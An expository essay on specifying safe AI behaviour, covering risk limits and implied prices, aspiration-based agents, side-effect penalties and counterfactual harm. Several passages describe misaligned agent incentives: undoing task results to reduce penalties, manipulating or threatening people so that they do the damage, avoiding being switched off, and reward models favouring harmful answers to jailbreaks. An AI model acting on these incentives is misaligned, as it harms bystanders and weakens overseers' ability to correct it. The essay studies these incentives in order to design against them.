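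Policies that involve chance are harder to exclude. A robot that tosses a coin at every visit leaves doors open half the time. It scores 5 and −5, so it passes, even though it will often leave both doors open. Changing the minimums can't fix this, because the robot's average visits are exactly halfway between those of the two acceptable policies. Any limits on averages that allow both policies must also allow everything in between.

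### Limits and the prices they imply

The most familiar specification of this kind combines a limit with something to maximise. In a *constrained problem*, the agent chooses the policy π that makes the expected benefit B(π) as large as possible, subject to the expected harm H(π) being at most d:

maximise B(π) subject to H(π) ≤ d

Suppose a delivery car has three routes, and that harm means one serious injury. With a limit of 1%, the motorway is out, and the car takes the ring road because it has a greater benefit than the back lanes. A designer could instead subtract a penalty, λ × H, from the benefit and let the car maximise the result:

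| Route | Benefit | Chance of harm | Score, λ = 50 | Score, λ = 100 | Score, λ = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 10 | 4% | 8 | 6 | −6 |
| Ring road | 8 | 1% | 7.5 | 7 | 4 |
| Back lanes | 5 | 0% | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The ring road scores higher than the motorway when 8 − 0.01λ is more than 10 − 0.04λ, so λ must be above 66.7. It scores higher than the back lanes when 8 − 0.01λ is more than 5, so λ must be below 300. Any penalty between 66.7 and 300 therefore leads to the same choice as the 1% limit. Whoever set the limit has implicitly chosen a penalty for an injury in that range, whether or not they would be willing to name one.

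Working out the implied price of the harm is a useful check on the limit. If a unit of benefit is worth $1,000, the 1% limit implies that avoiding the harm is worth between $66,700 and $300,000. That may be defensible for a broken arm. For a death, it is far below the $11.6 million value of a statistical life, and a car that applied the higher figure would take the back lanes. A 1% limit is therefore extremely lax for a fatal accident on a delivery run.

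If the car can mix routes, the rate at which benefit is traded against harm narrows to a single figure. With a limit of 2%, the best plan is to take the motorway on one trip in three and the ring road otherwise, for an average benefit of about 8.7. Tightening the limit slightly then reduces the average benefit by 66.7 per unit of harm. With a limit of 0.5%, the car would divide its trips equally between the ring road and the back lanes, and the rate would be 300.

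A limit and a penalty that lead to the same choice today can lead to different choices when circumstances change. Suppose an emergency makes every delivery ten times as valuable, so that the benefits are 100, 80 and 50. With the 1% limit, the car still takes the ring road, and the penalty that would produce the same choice rises to between 667 and 3,000. With a penalty of 100, the scores become 96, 79 and 50, and the car takes the motorway, at four times the risk. The limit keeps the risk fixed as the benefits grow, whereas the penalty allows it to rise. The penalty seems better if the person at risk is the passenger who needs the delivery. The limit seems better if the risk falls on a cyclist who gains nothing from the delivery, since it is at least odd that the cyclist should have to accept more danger because a parcel has become more valuable.

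The example also shows why Skalse and Abate found no weighted sum that could replace a threshold. A penalty of 200 puts the three routes in the right order, with the ring road scoring 6, the back lanes 5 and the motorway 2. A car that takes the motorway on one trip in ten and the ring road on the rest has an average benefit of 8.2 and a risk of 1.3%. It breaks the limit, yet it scores 5.6, which is higher than the acceptable back lanes. Changing the penalty won't help, because as long as the ring road is best, a car that takes the motorway rarely enough will score nearly as well. If training stopped at such a policy, the developer would see a good score even though the car was unacceptable.

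Limits have problems of their own. If a new survey puts the risk on the ring road at 1.1%, the car must switch to the back lanes and lose more than a third of its benefit over a difference that may be a measurement error. With a penalty of 100 instead of a limit, the ring road would still score comfortably higher. If all the routes exceed 1%, the constrained problem has no solution unless the designer adds a rule, such as taking the least harmful route or staying at home. The designer also has to choose whether the limit applies to one trip, many trips or all cars, because a 1% risk per trip gives one car a 63% chance of causing at least one injury in a hundred independent trips.

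### Agents that aim for enough

A constrained agent still maximises something within its limits. If the benefit leaves out something important, or the measure of harm has a gap, the agent has an incentive to exploit it. An alternative is to stop maximising. *Satisficing* means choosing an option that meets a set level of adequacy instead of looking for the best one. This alone offers limited protection, because the most extreme plan usually meets the level too, and a satisficer is free to choose it. In *quantilization*, which Jessica Taylor introduced in 2015, the agent ranks a base range of actions by expected return and picks at random from, say, the top 10%.

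Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, developed a more general design. One of them is Jobst Heitzig, who had helped to start SatisfIA, a research project on such agents. The agent keeps track of several measures of the world, none of which it has to treat as good or bad. Its goal is an *aspiration set*, the region in which the expected totals of these measures should fall. For example, someone might ask for ten pieces of fruit, oranges or apples, at no more than €1 each. With o oranges, a apples and a total cost of c euros, the aspiration set is

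{(o, a, c) : o ≥ 0, a ≥ 0, c ≤ o + a = 10}

If a shopper asks for ten apples, an eleventh doesn't count as an improvement, and the shopper never has to say how many apples an orange is worth. In the same format, a user can set probability thresholds for events, asking for at least α for every desirable event and at most β for every undesirable one.

To meet an aspiration, the agent uses its model of the world to work out which expected totals it could still achieve from the current state and after each possible action. It then considers some candidate actions and gives each a reachable target by shifting the current target and, if necessary, shrinking it. It chooses the probabilities of the candidates so that the average of these targets stays inside the aspiration set. After acting, it sets a new reachable target for the state it is now in. The new targets, averaged over everything that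 could have happened, fit inside the old one. Repeating this at every step guarantees that the agent fulfils its aspiration in expectation, provided that the aspiration was initially feasible and the model is correct.

With a single measure, such as the benefit of the delivery routes, if the agent's preferred action would make the expected total too high, the agent mixes in another action that lowers it. *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm*, from the SatisfIA project, proves the guarantee for this simplest kind of goal, in which an expected value must equal a target.

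The project's reasons for avoiding maximisation are partly about values. *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* argues that people have never agreed on universal values and that a safe utility function for everyone may not exist. An aspiration doesn't remove this disagreement, because someone still has to decide which outcomes the set includes, but it does make some disagreements irrelevant. If one person ranks the motorway first and another the back lanes, but both find the ring road acceptable, they don't have to agree on a ranking.

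A set of acceptable outcomes doesn't determine which plan the agent follows. Suppose the delivery car's aspiration is an expected benefit of exactly 7. It could take the motorway on 40% of trips and the back lanes on the rest, with a 1.6% risk of harm. Or it could take the ring road on two trips in three and the back lanes otherwise, with a risk of about 0.7%. Both plans meet the aspiration. A user can exclude the riskier plan by adding a 1% limit on the risk of harm, but must first think of the problem.

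Dima and colleagues propose to use the remaining freedom for safety. The agent can prefer actions that make the total less variable. This matters because the guarantee covers only averages, so a shopper who buys 20 apples half the time and nothing otherwise would also fulfil the request for ten. Another criterion is how closely the agent follows a default policy, perhaps one learned from people doing similar tasks. A third, the *disordering potential*, measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried to, or if it broke down. An agent that keeps this low stays away from positions where a failure could cause chaos. The agent gives each action a in a suitable group a probability in proportion to

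exp(−β × Σ αⱼ gⱼ(a))

where each gⱼ(a) is a safety criterion, αⱼ is its weight, and β sets how strongly the agent favours the better-scoring actions. Dima and colleagues deliberately keep some randomness, on the grounds that a random adequate action is unlikely to be "special in a harmful way". That depends on harmful actions being rare among the adequate ones, which isn't true of every task.

The SatisfIA project works on the hypothesis that useful safety criteria exist that are "largely unrelated to concrete human values". This is plausible for detecting extreme behaviour, and if true, it would let designers make an agent safer without first settling what is good. But the criteria aren't neutral. Predictability is much more desirable in a warehouse agent than in one that helps people to challenge an unfair system. A default policy learned from people includes their bad habits. The weights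 αⱼ determine how much of one kind of safety can be traded for another, so the designer still has to make the judgements that a reward function requires, although less is at stake because every candidate already fits the aspiration.

No one knows how well any of this would work in powerful systems. The guarantee applies to finite environments that have known probabilities and never return to an earlier state. Dima and colleagues had only preliminary results for versions that learn, with a single measure. The project also assumes that people write the decision procedure by hand and keep it separate from the model of the world, which rules out using one large neural network as the whole agent. In spring 2024 its members described the work as exploratory and reported no clear conclusions.

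### Where the limits come from

Constraints and aspirations also require someone to choose the 1%. Engineers and regulators have faced such choices for decades, particularly over nuclear power. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) observe in *Facts vs. Fears* that even plentiful statistics cannot settle a policy without human judgement. *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980) is a guide to making such judgements, prepared for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Their later book (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1984) compares three approaches, and designers of AI agents use recognisable versions of all three.

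*Professional judgement* leaves the decision to technical experts, such as an engineer who adjusts a crash penalty until the car drives well. *Bootstrapping* uses the risks that people tolerated in the past as a guide to what they should accept now. Comparing a self-driving car with teenage drivers does this, and it carries over whatever was unfair or careless about the old arrangement. *Formal analysis* breaks the decision into parts, estimates the costs and benefits, and calculates an answer, as when a designer uses the value of a statistical life. People who agree on the method of calculation may wrongly assume that they also agree on the answer.

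A risk limit that is right for one decision may be wrong for another. Derby and Keeney (1981), in *Risk Analysis*, argue that a responsible decision about acceptable risk has to address the alternatives, the objectives, the uncertainty and the values involved. Suppose a new bypass offered the delivery car a benefit of 8 with a 0.2% chance of injury. The ring road would still be within the 1% limit, but taking it would be hard to justify. An agent that maximised benefit within the limit would nevertheless be indifferent between the two roads. The limit was reasonable only because nothing better was available, and a specification that gives the limit without that reason can't be updated when a better option appears.

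Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, disputes the idea of a *de minimis* risk, one too small to need further consideration. He argues that people shouldn't judge whether a risk is acceptable without considering the benefits of the technology that causes it and the views of everyone who may be exposed. The first requirement counts against any universal ceiling on harm for AI agents, because even a tiny risk can be unacceptable if the technology does nothing useful. The second is harder to meet for AI agents, such as cars or software agents that can affect almost anyone, than for a power station with identifiable neighbours.

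Cole and Withey (1981) thought it premature to specify general thresholds of "socially acceptable" risk, given how little anyone knew about the weight people give to perceived risk in their decisions. They expected members of the public and political groups to challenge the results of formal methods. Their caution is understandable, but an agent will act on some level of risk from its first day even if its designer doesn't specify one, so a provisional limit that people can challenge is better than one that nobody has noticed.

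Makers of advanced AI models now face a version of the same problem under European rules. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary and offers companies one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Independent experts led the drafting of its safety and security chapter, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. According to the chairs' statement in *AI Act Documents*, the chapter concerns obligations that apply only to providers of the most advanced models, which the Act treats as carrying systemic risk.

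Companies that sign the code commit to specifying their own criteria for accepting systemic risks, rather than meeting one level set for everybody. They also commit to determining whether a model's risks are acceptable, deciding on that basis whether to go ahead with developing, selling or using it, and taking safety measures that keep the risks acceptable by the same determination. A company with lax criteria would therefore have less to do before release.

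There are good reasons to leave the criteria to the companies at this stage. They know the most about their models, and a number fixed in 2025 could soon have become obsolete. Requiring each company to state its criteria also improves on leaving them implicit in its decisions, because other people can then compare the decisions with the stated criteria. But this is what Fischhoff and colleagues call professional judgement, made by experts whose employer gains from a favourable answer, and most of the people exposed to the risk don't work for these companies.

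METR (2025) published a template that companies can adapt for their safety frameworks, based mainly on the code's safety chapter. Its risk assessment part has sections on deciding whether risks are acceptable, on "similarly safe or safer models", and on how long it may take to reach higher tiers of risk. Comparing a new model with one already in use is a form of bootstrapping, so it is only as sound as the original decision to accept the older model. METR notes that the template, which mixes sample wording with placeholders, doesn't necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework. A shared template makes it easier to compare what companies say, but two companies could follow every section and still accept very different risks.

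## Penalising side effects, and whose losses count

A limit on crashes protects people only from crashes. To protect everything a robot might damage, a designer would have to think of each thing and set a limit for it. Some researchers have tried to avoid this by penalising the agent for changing the world while it pursues its goal.

Side effects are unwanted changes that an agent causes although its stated goal doesn't mention them. In the standard toy case, a robot must cross a room with a vase on the shortest path. If the reward covers only reaching the other side, the robot breaks the vase. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) proposed a general concept of "low impact" that would stop even a powerful AI with a dangerous goal from altering the world extensively. Arbital's *Low impact* explains why this might be easier than teaching an agent what to leave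 alone. A list of everything that matters is long and fragile, and one omission could be catastrophic, whereas "have fewer side effects" may have a simple core that an agent can learn with a manageable amount of training.

Alex Turner, one of the main researchers on the subject, told AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, that one practical use was stopping a robot from breaking things in a place where breakages are permanent. Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind told AXRP that she saw the work as a minimal form of value alignment, in which the agent might not do exactly what people want but would at least avoid disasters.

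### What the agent's effects are compared with

Most proposals fit a formula that Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, use to compare them:

R(s) = R_spec(s) − λ × d(s, b)

R_spec is the reward the designer wrote, and s is the current state of the world. The baseline b is the state to compare s with, d measures how far the two differ, and λ sets how much the difference matters.

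The obvious baseline is the world as it was when the agent started. Krakovna and her colleagues tested this baseline in small grid simulations, including one where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a person who will eat it, while the agent has an unrelated errand. Eating the sushi changes the world from its starting state. The penalty therefore gives the agent a reason to push the sushi off the belt before the person gets it, whereas an agent without the penalty leaves it alone.

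A baseline of inaction from the start is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent no longer gains by interfering. But suppose the agent's job is to take a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase breaks in the baseline, so after collecting its reward for the rescue, the agent can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. Researchers call this *offsetting*.

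Turner and his colleagues avoided offsetting by restarting the comparison at every step, so that the baseline is inaction from now on. Once the vase is off the belt, an intact vase is the default, and breaking it would be a change. Krakovna at first thought this was the best of the three baselines, but changed her mind after considering an agent that opens the front door to go to the shops. The open door then becomes the default, together with whatever the wind knocks over inside, and closing the door counts as a change.

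In both cases the agent undoes something it did. People object to this in the first case because the intact vase was the purpose of the task, but want it in the second because the open door was only a means of getting out. The baseline therefore has to reflect the task's purpose. By 2021 Krakovna preferred a baseline of inaction from the start, using the reward function to protect the task's purpose, for instance by rewarding the agent for every moment that the vase is intact.

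Lindner and colleagues find three problems with this remedy. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore the side effects of finishing the task. Many tasks have no clear end. An agent that keeps collecting reward after finishing also has a reason to avoid being switched off. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Krakovna, added the example of a cancer cure, whose benefits include everything patients do with their extra years. No designer could write a reward for each one. Krakovna agreed that she had no good answer, and thought the agent might need some information about human preferences.

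Inaction can also be a dangerous baseline. A car that does nothing on a motorway will probably crash, so a penalty for departing from inaction would discourage the car from steering. Lindner and colleagues suggest replacing inaction with a policy that experts know to be safe, where one exists. Someone then has to decide which way of driving is safe enough.

### Two ways to measure change

*Relative reachability*, which Krakovna and her colleagues proposed, measures lost options. For every state x that the world could be in, it compares how easily the agent could get there from the baseline with how easily it can get there now:

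d = average over x of max(0, reach(b, x) − reach(s, x))

The reachability of a state is γⁿ, where n is the number of steps the agent needs to get there and γ is the discount factor. It is zero if the agent can't reach the state.

Suppose a robot can stand in any of ten places in a room, and the vase is either intact or broken, which makes 20 states. Breaking the vase permanently makes the ten intact states unreachable, so the penalty is about 0.5, ignoring the time it takes to walk around. If the robot could mend the vase in 20 steps, with γ = 0.99, the intact states would keep about 82% of their reachability and the penalty would be about 0.09.

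Counting options makes finer distinctions than asking whether the agent can undo its actions. In Krakovna's main test, a box is in the agent's way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck, while a longer route leaves it where the agent can still move it. The agent can't restore the exact starting position either way, because it ends up on the other side of the box. A penalty for being unable to return to the start is therefore the same for both routes, and an agent with that penalty pushed the box into the corner. Agents with a relative reachability penalty took the longer route.

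*Attainable utility preservation*, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, also passed this test. It measures goals instead of states. The designer gives the agent some auxiliary reward functions, which it doesn't pursue, and the penalty is the average change in how well it could do on each of them if it tried:

d = (1/N) × Σ |Vᵢ(b) − Vᵢ(s)|

N is the number of auxiliary goals, and Vᵢ is the value that the agent could attain on goal i. Suppose there are four such goals. If breaking the vase cuts the attainable value of one goal from 10 to 0, the penalty is 2.5. If the robot takes a master key that raises the attainable value of each goal from 2 to 6, the penalty is 4, because the formula counts gains as well as losses. Relative reachability would not penalise taking the key. Counting gains gives an agent a reason not to collect tools and resources that would be useful for almost anything.

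Both formulas give every state or goal an equal weight when averaging, so the result depends on how the designer describes the world, even though neither formula refers to vases, people or values. Suppose the wall in the room above can also be either clean or permanently scratched. Scratching it would rule out half of all the states, just as breaking the vase would, whether the scratch ran across bare plaster or a mural. If the designer then describes nine possible positions for the intact vase instead of one, breaking it rules out 90% of the states and counts as much worse than the scratch, although nobody values the vase any more than before.

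Choosing the weight λ also takes judgement, because it sets how much these losses count relative to the task. Lindner and colleagues describe the usual practice of starting with a high λ, at which the agent does nothing, and lowering it until the agent behaves as desired. They cite Armstrong and Levinstein's warning that the useful range can be very small. A designer who lowers λ in steps may therefore skip that range and end up with an unsafe agent.

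### The bucket of water

In *Reversible changes*, Armstrong (2019) tested whether we can do without value judgements, using the example of a robot that must cross a shallow pool. At the edge stands a bucket of water with a slightly different balance of salts from the pool. The robot's fastest route is to run through the pool, kicking the bucket into it.

Even with the same bucket and pool, whether the robot could undo spilling the bucket's water into the pool depends on what people care about. If they care only about having a bucketful of water, the robot can refill the bucket from the pool. If someone had balanced the salts in the water for an industrial process, restoring that balance would take a lot of difficult work. If the water was the last bathwater of someone's late husband, nothing can replace it.

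Armstrong argues that an agent can't always go round the bucket just in case. Nearly every action is irreversible under some conceivable preference, so an agent that always played safe would never do anything. It has to be willing to kick the bucket when nobody minds and there is something to gain, and both conditions are value judgements.

Lindner and colleagues make a related argument using an AI system that controls a chemical plant. Its reward is the rate of production minus λ times the mass of waste. Suppose one reaction makes 10 units of product with 2 kg of toxic waste, and another makes 10 units with 5 kg of oxygen. The scores are 10 − 2λ and 10 − 5λ, so the toxic reaction scores higher at any positive λ. Above λ = 5, the system shuts the plant down. No positive λ makes it choose the harmless reaction, because the penalty depends on the mass of the waste and not on how harmful it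 is. The same penalty would discourage the system from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it found a way to do this at no cost.

Krakovna told AXRP that an impact measure that is both useful and independent of values is "probably not possible". Preferences can enter through the description of the world or the weights on different options. This doesn't trouble her much, since a penalty is still worth having if it needs less information about people than learning all their values would. Armstrong agrees that low impact requires some human preferences but not all, since people with very different values can agree on what counts as low impact.

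In a reply to Armstrong's post, Turner rejects its framing of the problem. He never meant an agent to look at the world and infer what people would mind losing. His agent would walk round the bucket, because kicking it would change how well the agent could do on most goals, and he sees no real risk in leaving the bucket alone. He mainly wants to prevent an agent from taking power away from people. As long as people keep their power, they can correct the agent and still get what they want from it. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* similarly suggests that guaranteeing that an agent learns the right goal may be difficult, but keeping that goal within reach may be more feasible.

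The experiments give this position some support. In simple problems, Turner and his colleagues' agents avoided side effects using randomly selected auxiliary goals, although nobody had told them which objects mattered. One explanation is that the designers had put little in these worlds except the objects that mattered. A random goal in a world that consists of a box and a few walls is quite likely to involve the box. Krakovna argues more generally, in her reply to Armstrong's post, that without information about preferences, nothing guarantees that the description of the world keeps the distinctions people care about, and an agent could assign the same penalty to kicking a worthless bucket and a precious one.

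Later results weaken that explanation a little. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli moved to SafeLife, a more complicated simulated environment, and used a single auxiliary goal. They computed it with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its input, so nobody had to choose the goal by hand. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) reports that this worked well. SafeLife is still a game, though, and someone had to decide which changes in it were bad in order to score the agents.

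Krakovna and her colleagues later derived almost the same penalty from the idea that side effects matter because someone may want to do other things in the same place afterwards, such as putting flowers in the vase. They reward the agent for keeping such future tasks possible, except those that would have become impossible anyway. In environments without chance, the result is equivalent to relative reachability. The method makes explicit that someone has to supply the list of future tasks and their probabilities. Lindner and colleagues conclude that this method and Turner's both need a specification of which tasks might matter, and that choosing them well enough is an open problem.

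Turner's position seems strongest for catastrophes. An agent that seizes a city's water supply makes almost everybody less able to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty could discourage this without much information about their values. The bathwater case is different because only one person loses anything, and the loss barely affects what anyone can do next. A designer who wants an agent to behave acceptably around other people's belongings, as well as avoid disaster, needs to know something about what those people value.

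Another gap is that these penalties measure the agent's own abilities. A strong robot that leaves a crate on a wheelchair ramp can move it again in seconds, so its options hardly change. A wheelchair user who arrives in the meantime can't get into the building.

### When other people act too

The sushi case was easy because the person would have eaten the sushi whatever the agent did. But people also react to what agents do. Suppose the parcel robot delivers a tin of red paint and the recipient paints the office with it. If the robot had done nothing, the walls would still be white, so with inaction as the baseline, the robot is penalised for the red walls. This gives it a reason to stop the recipient from painting, or to withhold the tin.

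Turner calls such an agent "clingy" in *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures*, because it keeps other people from having effects as well as avoiding its own. He proposes subtracting the effects of people's own choices. At each step, the agent simulates what would happen if it carried out the next part of its plan and then stopped, and what would happen if it stopped before that part. In both simulations, people behave as they would if they saw the agent follow its plan, so their choices cancel out. The agent is penalised only for effects that its own step adds and that actually occur. This works only if the agent can identify everyone involved and predict their behaviour perfectly.

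Excusing the agent for what people do creates the opposite problem. A robot that wants a locked cupboard out of the way can hand a crowbar to a colleague who has lost the key. The colleague does the damage, and the robot incurs no penalty. The robot could also use threats. Turner concluded that the choice lies on a continuum. At one end, the agent answers for everything that follows from its actions and gains from depriving others of their freedom. At the other, it answers only for itself, which is safe only if nobody can manipulate the people around it.

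A comment on the post disputes part of this, arguing that freezing people in place is a large change, so an agent penalised for human reactions might try not to influence people at all, which would be welcome. That seems right for an agent that would have to lock people up to control them. It is less reassuring for the robot with the paint, which could control people just by keeping the tin.

Turner doubted that any formula could distinguish an agent that forces someone at gunpoint to break a vase from one that does something before a person decides, for their own reasons, to break it. Courts and employers routinely distinguish persuasion from pressure, but they do so by judging which kinds of influence are acceptable. Turner suspected that no concise solution avoids such judgements, though he allowed that he might have missed one.

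### How much to care about others

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues drop the aim of ignoring values and ask the agent to consider how others will fare. They quote a 2016 remark by Amodei and colleagues that if everyone likes a side effect, there is no need to avoid it. Their agent receives its ordinary reward, multiplied by a *caring coefficient* α₁, and when it finishes it also receives

γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s)

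Each V is a guess at how much reward somebody else can expect if the agent leaves the world in state s. P(V) is the probability that the guess is correct, and α₂ is the caring coefficient for others. Setting α₂ to zero gives an ordinary selfish agent, while setting α₁ to zero gives one that ignores its own reward.

In one experiment, two agents each have to collect wood and a hammer, build a box in a factory, and leave. The factory needs a key, and there is only one. The second agent follows a fixed routine. The first learns its behaviour, and its total includes the second agent's reward multiplied by α₂, while α₁ stays at 1:

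| Value of α₂ | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Waits until the second agent has used the key | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Returning the key loses the first agent 1 point and saves the second 90, so the first agent returns it as soon as the weight α₂ exceeds 1/90. Almost any concern for others is enough, so people who disagree widely about how much an agent should care would still agree that it should return the key. Letting the second agent go first loses the first agent 8 points and saves the second 8. The total is the same either way, so who waits depends only on the weight, and at a weight of exactly 1 the first agent is indifferent. A weight of 1 also treats the agents equally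 only if their points are worth the same, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues note that comparing rewards between agents is a classic philosophical problem.

Caring more about others isn't always better for the group. In a version where the agents take turns, the first agent can also carry extra wood and a hammer to the factory for the second. When α₂ is high, the first agent makes large sacrifices to spare the second work that the second could have done with no more effort.

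Caring about one party can also mean restricting another. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues give an example with three agents who each lose a point for every step to an exit. The shortest path crosses agent 2's garden, and agent 2 loses 20 points whenever someone walks through it. Agent 1 weighs agent 3's reward equally with its own. If it gives agent 2 no weight, it cuts through the garden, and with a weight of 1 it walks round. With a weight of 10 it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces agent 3 to walk round as well, because preventing one more crossing is then worth 200 points to agent 1. The fence would become worthwhile at a weight somewhat above 2.5, depending on the length of agent 3's detour. This is clinginess again, but here it is a deliberate result of the weights. Whether it is acceptable depends on whether agent 2 has a right to keep people out of the garden, which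 the points don't record.

Even with the weights fixed, a designer can combine the effects on different people in several ways. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues compare three formulas for the extra reward. The average version is the one above. The worst-case version counts only the lowest V(s). The no-worsening version replaces each V(s) with the lower of V(s) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, so the agent loses reward for making someone worse off and gains nothing for making them better off.

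Suppose a robot has finished with a shared trolley and can leave it in any of three places. Three colleagues lose a point for each minute they walk to fetch it:

| Where the trolley ends up | Minutes for Ann, Ben and Cal | Average | Worst case | No worsening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the robot found it | 2, 4, 9 | −5 | −9 | −5 |
| Beside Ann and Ben | 1, 1, 10 | −4 | −10 | −5.3 |
| Closer to Cal | 5, 5, 6 | −5.3 | −6 | −6.3 |

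Each version puts the trolley in a different place. The average version moves it to Ann and Ben and adds a minute to the longest walk. The worst-case version helps Cal at the expense of the other two. The no-worsening version leaves the trolley where it is and most resembles a side-effect penalty. It also preserves any existing unfairness, since Cal still walks nine minutes only because the trolley happened to be far away when the robot found it. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues found the same pattern with agents who share a doll. The average version moved the doll closer to most of them, the worst-case version moved it closer to the farthest agent, and the no-worsening version left it in place.

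None of this is ready for use in a real office. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues don't explain how to obtain realistic guesses about what others want. An agent that expects to be penalised for its effects on others when it finishes may put off finishing forever, although they prove that it will finish if every step is penalised and there is no discounting. A negative coefficient would produce an agent that tries to make others worse off. But the framework makes the choice of whose losses count explicit, whereas a penalty on change leaves that choice implicit in how the states are described. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues include rivers and the climate among the "others", as well as people.

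### Harm, and the default it depends on

An agent that only has to avoid making people worse off needs a definition of "worse off", and philosophers have argued for decades about what that definition should be. On the usual account, an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turned this account into a formula that an algorithm can use.

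They start with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have an 80% recovery rate, so an agent that looks only at outcomes can't tell them apart, but doctors prefer the first. The formula compares what happened with what would have happened under a default action, here giving no treatment:

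h = Σ P(y*) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y))

U is the patient's utility, y is the actual outcome, and P(y*) is the probability that the default action would have led to outcome y*, given what happened. Treatment 1 never leaves anyone worse off than no treatment, so its expected harm is 0. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, half of whom would have survived without it, so its expected harm is 0.1. The benefit is 0.3 for treatment 1 and 0.4 for treatment 2, so benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both.

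To make an agent averse to harm, Richens and colleagues subtract λ × h from its utility. Any positive λ favours treatment 1. Choosing λ is harder if treatment 2 improves to 85% cured and 15% killed. Its expected harm is then 0.075, and it saves five more patients in every hundred than treatment 1. An agent with λ above about 0.67 would still choose treatment 1, accepting the five extra deaths to avoid killing anyone with the treatment itself. Many doctors might defend that choice, but a patient who cares only about surviving would want treatment 2.

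Measuring harm this way also separates what the agent did from what would have happened anyway. In another example, Alice has $80 in a volatile investment. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it, or make a clever trade that adds a certain $10 to her return. An assistant that maximises expected return multiplies the investment by 20, which could turn a loss of $100 into one of $2,000. A risk-averse assistant never makes the clever trade and may cancel the investment, because it treats market swings as effects of its own actions. An assistant that penalises harm relative to leaving the investment unchanged never lowers her expected return. Penalising harm can also bring large gains in medicine. In a model of the drug aripiprazole, fitted to clinical trial data, a slightly lower dose cut expected harm by 90% and the treatment's effect by only 2%.

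Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object to the formula's reliance on a default action. Suppose the default for a doctor is to follow clinical guidelines. A doctor who follows them and sets off a rare and terrible allergic reaction has taken the default action, so the formula gives a harm of zero, although the patient was plainly harmed. Beckers et al. instead propose a default utility, a level of wellbeing that the person could expect. An action harms someone if it leaves them below that level and if taking it, rather than some alternative, caused the worse outcome.

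Under their definition, an event can count as harm in one setting and not in another. A customer who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips and nearly always get them, but not in a European country where nobody expects a tip. A companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), measures harm as the shortfall from the default utility or the utility of the alternative, whichever is lower. If the customary tip is $10 and a customer leaves $4, the harm is $6, even if the customer could have afforded $30.

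Richens and colleagues reply that this definition sometimes implies there was harm when there wasn't, and that it is too hard to compute except in simple models. It can't handle their drug example, where the dose varies continuously. Beckers and colleagues expect most practical cases to be small enough to compute. That is more plausible for a court looking back at one accident than for an agent choosing among thousands of actions.

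In one of their cases, a self-driving car is eight seconds from a stationary car on the motorway. Its manufacturer assumes that a driver needs ten seconds to take over, so the car doesn't alert Bob, its driver, and steers into the safety fence. Bob is injured, though less badly than he would have been in a collision. If the default is that Bob stays uninjured, the car harmed him. The manufacturer can answer that the only alternative was worse, so the harm wasn't "strict" under this definition. Bob says that the car should have alerted him and that he would have steered round the obstacle. If the model includes that option and he is right about his driving, the harm is strict.

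Beckers and colleagues don't try to decide between Bob and the manufacturer. They give no general method for choosing the default, and they see the room for disagreement as an advantage because it shows exactly where the two sides differ. A regulator who adopted their definition would still have to decide whether passengers are entitled to arrive unhurt or only to be as safe as they would have been with a competent driver.

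## Learning what is acceptable from people who disagree

A designer can show people pairs of outputs, ask which is better, and train the agent on their answers. This is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, a standard way of fitting language models to human preferences. With RLHF, the designer doesn't have to write down what people would mind, define harm, or choose a default. But the answers come from many people, who often disagree.

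### Five steps from raters to a trained model

A developer has to choose raters, and therefore whose idea of a good answer counts. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical company whose chatbot helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Most of the customers are well off and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. Most users benefit slightly, but poorer students lose information they need to plan how to pay for college.

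The raters then need instructions, which define "better". In a well-known dataset from Anthropic, half of the comparisons record which answer was more helpful and honest, and the other half record which was more harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one scoring model on each half and one on both. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer:

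| What raters looked for | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Agrees with raters about which answer is more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| The more helpful answer | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| The more harmless answer | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both halves combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained only on harmlessness was no better than chance at recognising a helpful answer. Training on both halves of the data produced a compromise, and a different mix of comparisons would presumably have produced a different compromise.

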